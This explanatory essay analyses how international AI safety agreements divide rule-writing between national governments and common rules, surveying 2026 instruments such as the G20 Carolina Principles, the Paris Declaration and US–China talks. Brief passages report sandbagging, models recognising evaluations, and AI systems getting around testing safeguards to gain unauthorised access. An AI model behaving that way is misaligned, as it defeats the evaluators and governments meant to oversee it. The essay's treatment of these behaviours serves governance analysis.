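# National Design or Common Rules in International AI Safety Agreements

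## What an international AI safety agreement has to decide

In an international AI safety agreement, governments commit to reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The agreement can be a treaty, a political declaration or a shared code of practice. Negotiators' concerns include AI systems that help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and systems that escape human control. Governments have already produced many texts on the subject. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), one of these is binding on its parties and the rest are soft law, meaning statements without legal force.

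Governments that want to go further have to decide who writes the detailed rules. Under national design, each government chooses its own measures and targets, usually through pledge and review, in which parties announce their own commitments, report on them, and have others examine them at intervals before renewing them. Under common rules, all parties accept the same written obligations. A mixed design sets some requirements for all parties and lets national regulators decide how to meet them.

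### Why a government would want others bound

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory alone. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals researchers have published since 2023 and found three reasons for also having an international agreement. AI can cause harm outside the country where it was built. Competition between states may lead them to neglect safety. And because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, verifying how the hardware is used will probably require several countries to cooperate.

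Competition can discourage a country from adopting safety measures alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that draws on more than 100 experts, describe a trade-off between advancing a country's AI capabilities and adopting safety measures that could slow them. The trade-off is sharpest for a government that thinks other countries are not taking comparable measures. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at around seven months. If the United States made its companies hold back each new model for two months of testing, it would give up more than a quarter of that lead, and a few months later it might still face an untested foreign model of the same ability. If both countries held back their models for two months, neither would lose ground, but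 each would have to believe that the other was really testing.

A government has reasons to act even without an agreement, since its own citizens would be among the victims of a dangerous model. An agreement is useful to the extent that it leads governments to do more than they would alone.

### Four technical terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capabilities. That limit moves, so the set of frontier models changes from year to year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed cut-off for size or computation.

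Regulators tend to want something they can measure before a model is finished, so most proposals apply rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 executive order by President Biden required reports on models above 10^26. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mostly set lower thresholds, between 10^21 and 10^25. The case for such thresholds is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and that chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Even supporters treat the threshold as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers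 reach the same ability with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if dangerous capabilities become cheaper to train, more actors will be able to break an agreement. Some proposals have governments review the threshold once a year, and others every couple of months.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities might test whether a model can break into a computer network, deceive people, or copy itself to other machines. The methods are immature, and small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score substantially. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. High scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be no use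 to a novice trying to make a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues report, considers a low score more informative, because a model that cannot answer the questions is probably safe in that respect. That is true only if the model performs as well as it can on the test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

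A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Most take an if-then form. For example, if a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will add certain safeguards before releasing it. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

### Four choices that people run together

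International agreements can differ in many ways besides whether they are binding or voluntary, though debates often treat that one difference as settling the rest. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) divide an agreement's legal character into obligation (whether parties are legally bound), precision (how exactly the text defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether parties have authorized outsiders to interpret and apply the rules). They argue that each can vary independently. Bodansky made a similar separation in *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments*, shortly before the 2015 Paris climate conference. For an AI agreement, the most useful version separates four questions: who writes the rule, whether it is legally binding, who checks that parties keep it, and what follows a breach.

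An agreement can be legally binding or not, whether each government writes its own commitments or governments write them together. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but each government sets its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it, as Bodansky (2021) explains in *Paris Agreement*. Governments also wrote their own targets under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which was purely political. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries legally binding targets that governments had negotiated together. Common rules can also lack legal force. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, cite the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international standards and codes of practice for producing and labeling food safely, which nobody can enforce. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI is also voluntary, and it has the same eleven commitments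 for every company, as counted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

Legal force is also a poor guide to how much an agreement demands. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but its commitments were so general that they constrained hardly any of its parties. The precise obligations came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Even a single treaty can mix firm obligations with looser goals. One paragraph of the 1992 UN climate convention lists what parties "shall" do, while the next gives developed countries' emissions goal for the year 2000 only as an "aim".

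Negotiators also have to decide how compliance will be checked, which is a separate question from whether the agreement is binding or precise. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010) found that some agreements have intrusive monitoring while others rely on self-reporting, which is often unreliable. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was binding and quite precise, but its parties gave almost no authority to any outside body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord that included promises on human rights, was expressly non-binding, but its regular review conferences gave dissidents in the Soviet bloc something to organise around. Bodansky counts it among the most successful human rights instruments.

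AI developers themselves, private auditors, a country's own public institute, or foreigners could do the checking. Developers know their models best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Many governments are not ready to take over from them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation or verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

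Whether a rule is legally binding does not determine how severely a breach is punished, if at all. American law allows trade sanctions against a country that undermines an international conservation programme, even if that country has broken no legal obligation. Finke finds two accounts in the literature on AI agreements of what might follow a violation. In one, countries respond with the usual diplomatic tools, such as sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. In the other, the parties jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt a violator's work by withholding its key. Finke's own analysis assumes that no such keys exist, which leaves the risk of damage to its reputation as a great power's main reason to comply.

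In practice, some combinations are much more common than others. For instance, states almost never give a court real authority over rules that do not bind them. But whether negotiators choose national design or common rules, they still have to decide on inspection and penalties.

### One obligation, written twice

Take a duty that appears in many proposals: developers should test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before they release it. As a nationally designed commitment, it might read like this:

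> Every two years, each party shall publish the measures it will take to ensure that developers on its territory test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. Each party shall report on how it has carried out those measures.

As a common rule, it might read like this:

> Each party shall prohibit the release of any model whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP until an accredited evaluator has run the tests in Annex A and the model has scored below the limits in Annex B. Developers shall give the evaluator at least thirty days' access to the model, including a version without safeguards.

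The national version leaves almost every substantive decision to individual governments, including which models count as frontier models, which capabilities are dangerous, who runs the tests and what happens when a model does badly. One government might send in a team of specialists for two months while another accepts a two-page letter from the company, and both could truthfully report that developers had tested their models. But a government that learns of a better test in March can require it in April without anyone's permission.

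The common version closes most of those gaps but opens others. Someone has to accredit the evaluators and revise the annexes, and until the annexes are revised, every party is using outdated tests. The rule does not cover a company that trains a dangerous model with slightly less computation than the threshold. If the tests in Annex A are public, developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores will then make the model look better than it is. The limits in Annex B also depend on experts knowing what score indicates danger, which they cannot yet judge with much confidence for most capabilities.

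Both drafts apply only to models that are released, so neither covers a model that a company keeps for its own use. Both bind governments, but changing "shall" to "should" throughout would turn either into a recommendation without otherwise changing its content. Neither provides for outside checks on what governments report, or for penalties if a government allows the release of an untested model.

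A mixed agreement could list the capabilities for which every party must require tests and let national regulators choose the tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is among the proposals furthest from national design, because it calls for common restrictions on AI research itself. Even this proposal would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and reach the full agreement in stages.

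### Ambition, participation, verification and compliance

Bodansky, using a formula from the economist Scott Barrett, writes that how much good an agreement does depends on its ambition, participation and compliance. Ambition is how much more a party does under an agreement than it would without one. Participation covers which states join and what share of the relevant activity they account for. Compliance is whether a party does what it committed to do, however much or little that is.

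A country's compliance with a pledge doesn't show how ambitious the pledge was. Imagine a country whose AI companies already spend four weeks testing every frontier model. Its government pledges that they will spend at least four weeks, and they do. The government has complied fully, but the pledge had no ambition because it changed nothing. In a second country, companies do no testing. The government there pledges six weeks and gets them to do five. It has broken its commitment, but it has added five weeks of testing that would not otherwise have happened. The first case is familiar in treaty-making. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, observed that some agreements "simply ratify the status quo ante".

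An agreement's effect also depends on who joins and how often they comply. Suppose a strict agreement adds four weeks of testing, its parties account for half of the world's frontier models, and they comply nine times out of ten. Averaged over all frontier models, it adds 0.5 × 4 × 0.9 = 1.8 weeks. A mild agreement that requires one extra week, and that everyone joins and follows, adds only one week, so the strict agreement produces more testing on average. But if a single untested model could cause a catastrophe, the average is the wrong measure, and the half of frontier development outside the strict agreement matters more than the extra weeks of testing.

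The three quantities also affect one another. Legal force probably improves compliance, but it may deter some states from joining and lead others to promise less. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol partly because its targets were binding and the Senate would not have consented to them. Nobody knows the net effect in general. Bodansky notes that a proper test would require agreements that differ only in legal form.

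Verification means that others check whether a party is keeping its commitment, using evidence that party cannot easily falsify. A government's report on its own conduct is not verification, even if it is honest, and neither is a company's account of its own tests.

### Why AI is hard to observe from outside

Most of what an AI safety agreement would regulate happens in software and in company meetings, so it is harder to observe from outside than smokestack emissions or missile silos. Large data centres are visible, but they look much the same whether their chips are training a new frontier model or answering customers' questions. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep to themselves much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during development and how their models did on internal evaluations. The leading companies also have models in-house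 that are more capable than any they have released.

Access to models would solve only part of the problem. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, so an inspector with full permission to test one may still reach the wrong conclusion. An inspector who gets inside a missile silo, by contrast, can count the missiles.

Hidden information makes it hard to judge how ambitious a pledge is, as well as whether a government is keeping it. Other governments cannot tell whether a pledge of four weeks' testing is a real concession unless they know how long the companies concerned tested before, and usually only those companies can tell them.

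## What existing AI agreements leave to national governments

Six international arrangements on AI took shape between July and November 2026, ranging from a new organisation in Shanghai to an alert channel between the United States and China. A seventh, a human rights treaty, dates from 2024. The relevant questions for each are who writes the rule, whether it is binding, who reviews it and what happens after a breach.

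### A binding treaty with an open choice at its centre

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty about protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven non-member countries. China did not take part in the negotiations. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

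A country must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound by its obligations. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In the autumn of 2025, a year after the first signatures, it still had too few ratifications to take effect. The Council's treaty office publishes the current count.

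Governments wrote the obligations together, in the same words for every party, so in form they are common rules. Parties must protect human rights and democratic processes when AI systems are in use, have measures for identifying and reducing risks, and give people a way to complain when a system has violated their rights. But the wording is very general. Parties are usually required to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough can keep them as they are.

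The biggest choice the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves to governments is how to address risks from private companies. The convention's principles automatically apply to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The party declares its choice to the Council of Europe and may change it later.

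Nearly all frontier models come from private companies, so how a government chooses to apply an agreement to those companies matters a great deal for the systems that most worry safety negotiators. One government might pass a law requiring developers to assess and document the risks of their models, while another might publish guidance and otherwise rely on consumer law. Each could declare its method and reasonably claim to be complying.

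The convention also has large exclusions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion would usually cover a model that a company is still developing, possibly the most capable one it has.

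Each party reports to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the governments that have joined, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, but each country sets up or designates its own bodies for day-to-day oversight. Parties are supposed to settle disagreements through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention has no fines or trade measures, so a government that reported doing very little would probably not face much beyond difficult questions from the others.

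The convention is closer to the Paris climate agreement than to the Montreal Protocol, because parties have a legal duty to act and to report but largely decide for themselves what action to take.

### The G20's preference for existing regulators

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum of the largest economies, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU. Its ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and on 2 September 2026 endorsed guidelines the United States had proposed. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), the endorsement was unanimous and the guidelines are non-binding.

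*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) calls on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. The G20 ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules, so that a medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. They want new regulation only for problems that existing law cannot adequately handle, and they want officials to consider what a country loses by adopting a technology late. In a separate statement from the same meeting, the ministers say they aim to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks", informed by the principles.

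The principles do not rule out new AI regulators, although news reports presented them as an agreement to avoid creating any. Ministers favour existing frameworks "where appropriate" and accept new rules where there are gaps. The principles cover emerging technologies in general and do not mention AI by name, though the accompanying statement discusses it at length.

Regulation by sector suits frontier models poorly because the same model can write software for a bank and answer questions about virology. A medical regulator can check a diagnostic product built on that model, but it is not clear that any sector regulator is responsible for checking whether the model itself could help someone make a pathogen. The principles would allow one government to treat this as a gap and legislate, and another to decide that its laws against biological weapons already cover the problem.

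Some of the ministers who agreed were uneasy. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, pointed to vulnerabilities that rogue AI models had exposed and said that "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries".

The G20 principles are an unusually pure example of national design because they don't include even pledge and review. Members have not promised to announce their measures or let others examine them, and a government can follow the principles without changing any of its policies.

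### Common standards in two declarations

Less than three weeks later, on 21 September, a different group of governments issued a more demanding statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did the President of the European Commission. Norway and Finland are listed first, and the other countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories were reacting to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

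They call on companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also call on governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN member states to consider setting up an international institution that could write standards, help with verification and bring governments together once a model crosses a capability threshold.

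Such an institution would be a much bigger step towards common rules than anything in the G20 principles. It would write standards for everyone and help governments check that others were following them. The proposal does not specify what governments would do once the institution had convened them. The trigger would be a capability threshold rather than a compute threshold, so somebody would have to test the model first, and the other governments would have to believe the result.

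The Call is not binding for now. Its demand for mandatory testing is worded a little oddly, because it is addressed to companies and only a government can make a test mandatory. This would require legislation in each country, or at European level for the EU. The Call has no model law, deadline or review procedure. Other leaders can still endorse it.

Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye belong to the G20 and had therefore endorsed the Carolina Principles earlier that month. The two texts do not formally contradict each other, because the principles leave room for "engagement in international discussions" and the Call is a request for discussion. But the four governments signed both within three weeks, which shows that they have not committed themselves very far in either direction.

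The countries that did not sign the Call matter more than those that did. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. A UN scientific panel has estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Call's signatories share the remaining 10% or so with France, Japan, Britain, India and every other country.

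France, Japan and Britain did sign the next text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is dated 9 November and which the Government of the Netherlands has published in full. The other signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Germany, Australia, Singapore, Spain and the European Commission backed the Call but are not on the list. The United States, China and India signed neither text.

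Nine companies signed alongside the nine governments: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States government did not sign, but the signatures of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are American, partly make up for that. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Shared technical standards, tools and methods would support it, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. The signatories also agree to create a public repository and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format so that readers can compare them. This builds on work that AI companies began with the Seoul commitments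 of 2024 and on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

When the signatories turn from measuring models to deciding what is acceptable, they promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", overseen by those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The common framework would therefore help everyone test for, say, assistance with a biological weapon in the same way, but each national authority would still decide how much assistance is too much and whether the developer may release the model anyway.

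The word "recognized" lets a national authority adopt a standard that someone else wrote. If the authorities in Paris, London and Tokyo all recognized the same international standard, companies in those countries would in practice face a common rule, though no treaty required it. Each authority could also write its own standard without breaching the Declaration. Governments could move from one arrangement to the other without renegotiating the text.

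The clause's requirements for an American company at home are less clear. An executive order of June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing or clearance. It does not directly mention testing, and the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is identifying which models it covers. A federal centre has separate evaluation agreements with several developers, but Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether these would connect with the framework. A promise to comply strictly with a national authority's standards commits a company to little where the authority has set few.

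Some of the developers' own commitments are firmer. They promise to implement mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers models that have never been released, which the Council of Europe convention mostly does not. The commitment to outside testing is weaker, since developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate" and in line with their existing practices.

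The Declaration has no legal force, no secretariat and no deadline for the common framework. Its signatories arranged no review of their conduct. They see value in aligning how they classify incidents, but have agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incident reporting would help. If a developer broke a promise, any penalty would have to come from national law. The published evaluation findings might eventually let outsiders judge for themselves, but whoever publishes them also decides which findings are too sensitive to include.

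### New forums in Geneva and Shanghai

Two other developments of 2026 created places to negotiate and left the rules for later, if there are to be any.

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Tanner and colleagues, no earlier international meeting on AI had brought together all 193 UN members, companies, researchers and civil society. Participants in this broad forum have few obligations, and it has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. A 40-member scientific panel with a three-year term informs the Dialogue. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they believed recommendations would politicize the evidence.

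Six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which help explain why the UN is not close to common safety rules. Governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help acquiring the skills and infrastructure to use and govern AI. No other group did, and most put safety first. The governments' ranking makes sense for those with no frontier developer on their territory, so a proposal for strict testing rules would probably need to include something else these governments want.

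Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China's foreign minister signed the agreement, and the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony.

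China says that the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, and Chinese officials have also described it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Neither description includes a rule about how developers must test or release a model. An agreement that founds an organisation can be a binding treaty and still regulate only that organisation. Members could later use the organisation to write common standards. These might differ from any standards produced in Paris, since neither the United States nor any large Western economy is reported to be among the founders.

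### The United States, China and the British plan

China and the United States, which have most of the computing power, held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). However, on 26 September Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides would establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

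Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated that Washington wanted the US and China to share methods of testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less enthusiastic. He said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

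Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a shared definition of a serious incident, each government decides for itself what to report. If a Chinese company's model broke into a hospital network in a third country and the company shut it down within an hour, Beijing could reasonably report it to Washington or decide not to.

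Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The two leaders disagreed on AI, as the title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. The day after the meeting, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

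In the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent did not mention testing methods or the alert channel. He also did not make clear whether officials held the planned round of the dialogue alongside the leaders' meeting. By his account, the November meeting produced an agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions, but not the exchange of safety practices he had led people to expect.

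The military understanding is a common rule in content, because the same limit applies to both countries and neither gets to design its own version. It would be very hard to verify, though. Even with access to the records of a strike, an outside observer might find an officer's approval and still not know whether the officer had weighed the decision or had ten seconds to accept what the software proposed. Bessent mentioned no inspections or penalties.

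Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, Stanciuc reports. The G20 is an attractive venue because both the United States and China belong to it. But in 2026 its members could agree only on the Carolina Principles, and Trump has since rejected global regulation in front of Xi. A British text built on shared evaluation methods, which Britain has already endorsed in Paris, would therefore have better prospects than one that prescribed the same testing duties for everyone.

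### The instruments side by side

The British plan has no text to classify yet, so the table leaves it out.

| Instrument | Who writes the rule | Legally binding? | Who reviews | What follows a breach | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Governments jointly, in general terms; each chooses how to deal with private companies | Yes, for countries that ratify, once in force | Conference of the Parties, using national reports; national oversight bodies | Negotiation between parties | US signed in 2024; China did not |
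| G20 Carolina Principles (September 2026) | Each government | No | Nobody | Nothing | Both endorsed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Governments would coordinate common standards; possibly a new institution | No | Nobody yet; the institution would enable verification | Nothing | Neither |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Signatories jointly for evaluation methods; national authorities for safety standards | No | National authorities and independent evaluators; no international review | Whatever national law provides | Neither, though three large American companies signed |
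| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | Member governments, if they choose to write rules | Founding agreement is a treaty | No review of AI safety announced | No AI safety penalty announced | China only |
| UN Global Dialogue (first met July 2026) | Nobody; a forum for discussion | No | A scientific panel supplies evidence but does not assess countries | Nothing to breach | Both, as UN members |
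| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments; each judges which incidents to report | No formal AI agreement | Nobody announced | Nothing announced | Both |

Existing agreements lean heavily towards national design. None of them gives an outside body the power to stop a company from releasing a model, or to overrule a national authority that has allowed the release. Governments have also skipped most of the review that national design is meant to include. Only the Council of Europe convention requires governments to report on what they have done, and those reports will deal more with human rights in general than with frontier models.

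The last column of the table suggests one reason. The United States and China both take part where the text leaves safety rules to each government, or where there is little or no text. Neither has signed the declarations that come closest to common standards. There are too few cases to conclude that common standards kept them from signing, and Trump and Xi clearly have different objections. But anyone drafting common rules now is doing so without the governments that oversee most frontier development.

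Common rules are emerging mainly for how to measure models. The Paris signatories want shared tests and comparable results. At a UN-affiliated summit in July, a Chinese government academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities, and Bessent wanted to compare testing practices with Beijing. Tanner and colleagues organised a discussion among officials and experts that month and found general agreement that independent evaluation is needed beyond the government institutes. There is some danger that these efforts will produce two sets of common methods, one centred on Paris and one on Shanghai.

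A few common rules on substance also exist where governments already have strong institutions or a narrow shared interest. The EU's AI Act applies across the Union, although in 2026 the EU postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. In June, G7 leaders called for a harmonized approach to protecting children online, but their texts left out the reporting framework for AI companies that the G7 had begun in Hiroshima and updated a month earlier.

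Governments can agree on measurement more easily because they give up little by doing so. Britain and Japan could run the same test on the same model, get the same score, and still disagree about whether to allow its release. But if they published the score, other governments would know that one had accepted a risk the other had refused. At present, they usually cannot find this out.

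## The case for letting each country design its own measures

People who favour national design for AI often start from the Paris Agreement, under which governments choose their own emissions targets but accept procedures intended to make each target stronger than the last. Supporters expect those procedures to achieve much of what fixed rules would, with far more countries taking part.

### How the Paris Agreement works

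Every party to the Paris Agreement must prepare a nationally determined contribution, which sets out its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. The treaty has no formula for how large the target must be. Its permanent staff record each contribution in a public registry. Governments must submit a new contribution every five years, and they can strengthen an existing one at any time.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country's new contribution "will represent a progression" beyond its previous one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". A government that has pledged to cut emissions by 30% should make its next pledge more demanding, but it decides by how much.

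Governments also regularly submit an inventory of their emissions, using methods that the UN's scientific panel on climate change has accepted, and report on their progress towards the target. Technical experts check the report against common guidelines and identify where the country could improve. The government then discusses its progress with the other parties. Under the treaty, this process must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", and the reviewers have no power to change a country's target.

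Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties hold a global stocktake to compare their combined efforts with the treaty's goals. In the first one, they concluded that they were not collectively on track. The stocktake doesn't assess individual countries or divide the shortfall among them. Each government decides for itself how the result should affect its next contribution.

A committee of experts handles compliance by advising governments that fall behind. The treaty rules out fines and other punishment. A government can also leave by giving a year's notice, once the treaty has applied to it for three years.

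Whether each part is binding depends largely on its verb. "Shall" creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation, but governments disagreed about "will". The International Court of Justice addressed the question in an advisory opinion in July 2025.

| What a government does | Verb in the treaty | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a contribution, and a new one every five years | "shall" | Binding; submitting nothing is a breach |
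| Makes each contribution more demanding than the last | "will" | A binding standard in the Court's view, though not a precise one |
| Takes domestic measures aimed at its target | "shall" | Binding, but only as a duty to make best efforts |
| Meets the target | None | No duty |
| Reports emissions and progress, and undergoes expert review | "shall" | Binding |
| Adopts an economy-wide target for absolute cuts (developed countries) | "should" | Recommendation |

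The Court found that each government must do its utmost to make its contribution as ambitious as it can, and that the contributions together must be capable of holding warming to 1.5°C. It rejected the argument, made by some participants in the case, that the content of a contribution was entirely up to the government submitting it. The opinion is not binding either, although Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) calls its legal significance "far from symbolic".

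The Court's reasoning about private companies would suit AI well. The duty to make best efforts extends to what companies do, so a government could not excuse itself by pointing out that it doesn't build the models. Other parts of the Paris system would be harder to copy. The Court could derive a standard for national pledges from the 1.5°C goal, but AI safety has no such number. Countries set their own targets under Paris but count emissions in the same way, whereas nobody can add together two governments' promises to test models thoroughly. The five-year cycle would also have to be shorter. One that began in December 2021 would have started before the release of ChatGPT and ended in December 2026.

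### Getting governments to join

Supporters' simplest argument is that governments join agreements they can shape. The Kyoto Protocol set targets for 37 developed and formerly communist countries and the European Union. The Paris Agreement has more than 190 parties, and Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (2025) attributes much of that participation to the freedom the agreement gives them.

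That comparison slightly overstates Paris's advantage. Kyoto's negotiators did not give developing countries targets, so those countries' absence from the list doesn't show that they refused. The United States stayed out of Kyoto partly because the targets were binding, but President Trump has since taken it out of Paris twice, even though Paris let it set its own target.

The argument may still be stronger for AI than for climate, because an AI treaty would depend so heavily on the United States and China. The Paris Agreement could take effect only after 55 parties producing at least 55% of global emissions had ratified it. Suppose an AI treaty had the same condition, with computing power in place of emissions. The United States has enough of the world's computing power to block the treaty by staying out. The treaty could take effect without China, but it would not cover the second-largest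 group of frontier developers.

Both governments have accepted the G20 principles, which leave policy to each country. China also has its own reasons for wanting a role in the drafting. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* cites the view that China avoided the Council of Europe's convention to distance itself from Western efforts to set global norms and to become a rule-maker itself. The article also warns that competition may make both countries less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate. In that case, an agreement might appeal to them mainly because it required little of them.

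### Different legal systems

Governments also have different powers over companies. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how China has spent the past four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models, along with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. China first used this system to control the information AI produced, and has since extended it to labels for AI-generated content and rules for companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from these mechanisms but shouldn't copy the whole approach, because much of it conflicts with American ideas about free speech and the state's power over private companies.

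The American system is very different. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, as the government's largest source of expertise in testing frontier models. CAISI can make recommendations, but it cannot license a model or stop its release, and its arrangements with developers are voluntary. Some people in Washington see even voluntary review as the start of a licensing system. A treaty obliging every developer to register its models with the government would require little change in China but would draw the American government into a serious political fight.

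*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that the United States should concentrate on its domestic arrangements for now. Opportunities for international cooperation may be brief, and a country that already has working practices will be better prepared to take them. The paper also favours oversight by private organisations, partly because they can operate across borders more easily than governments.

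These differences justify letting each government choose how to impose safety requirements, but it is less clear that they justify letting each choose what to require. China could use its registration system to make developers test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and the United States could get the same test done through government contracts or liability law. Neither legal system prevents the two governments from agreeing that developers must run the test.

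### Learning before fixing the rules

Sheehan points out that even the leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it becomes more powerful. A treaty that prescribes one method could therefore commit every country to the wrong one.

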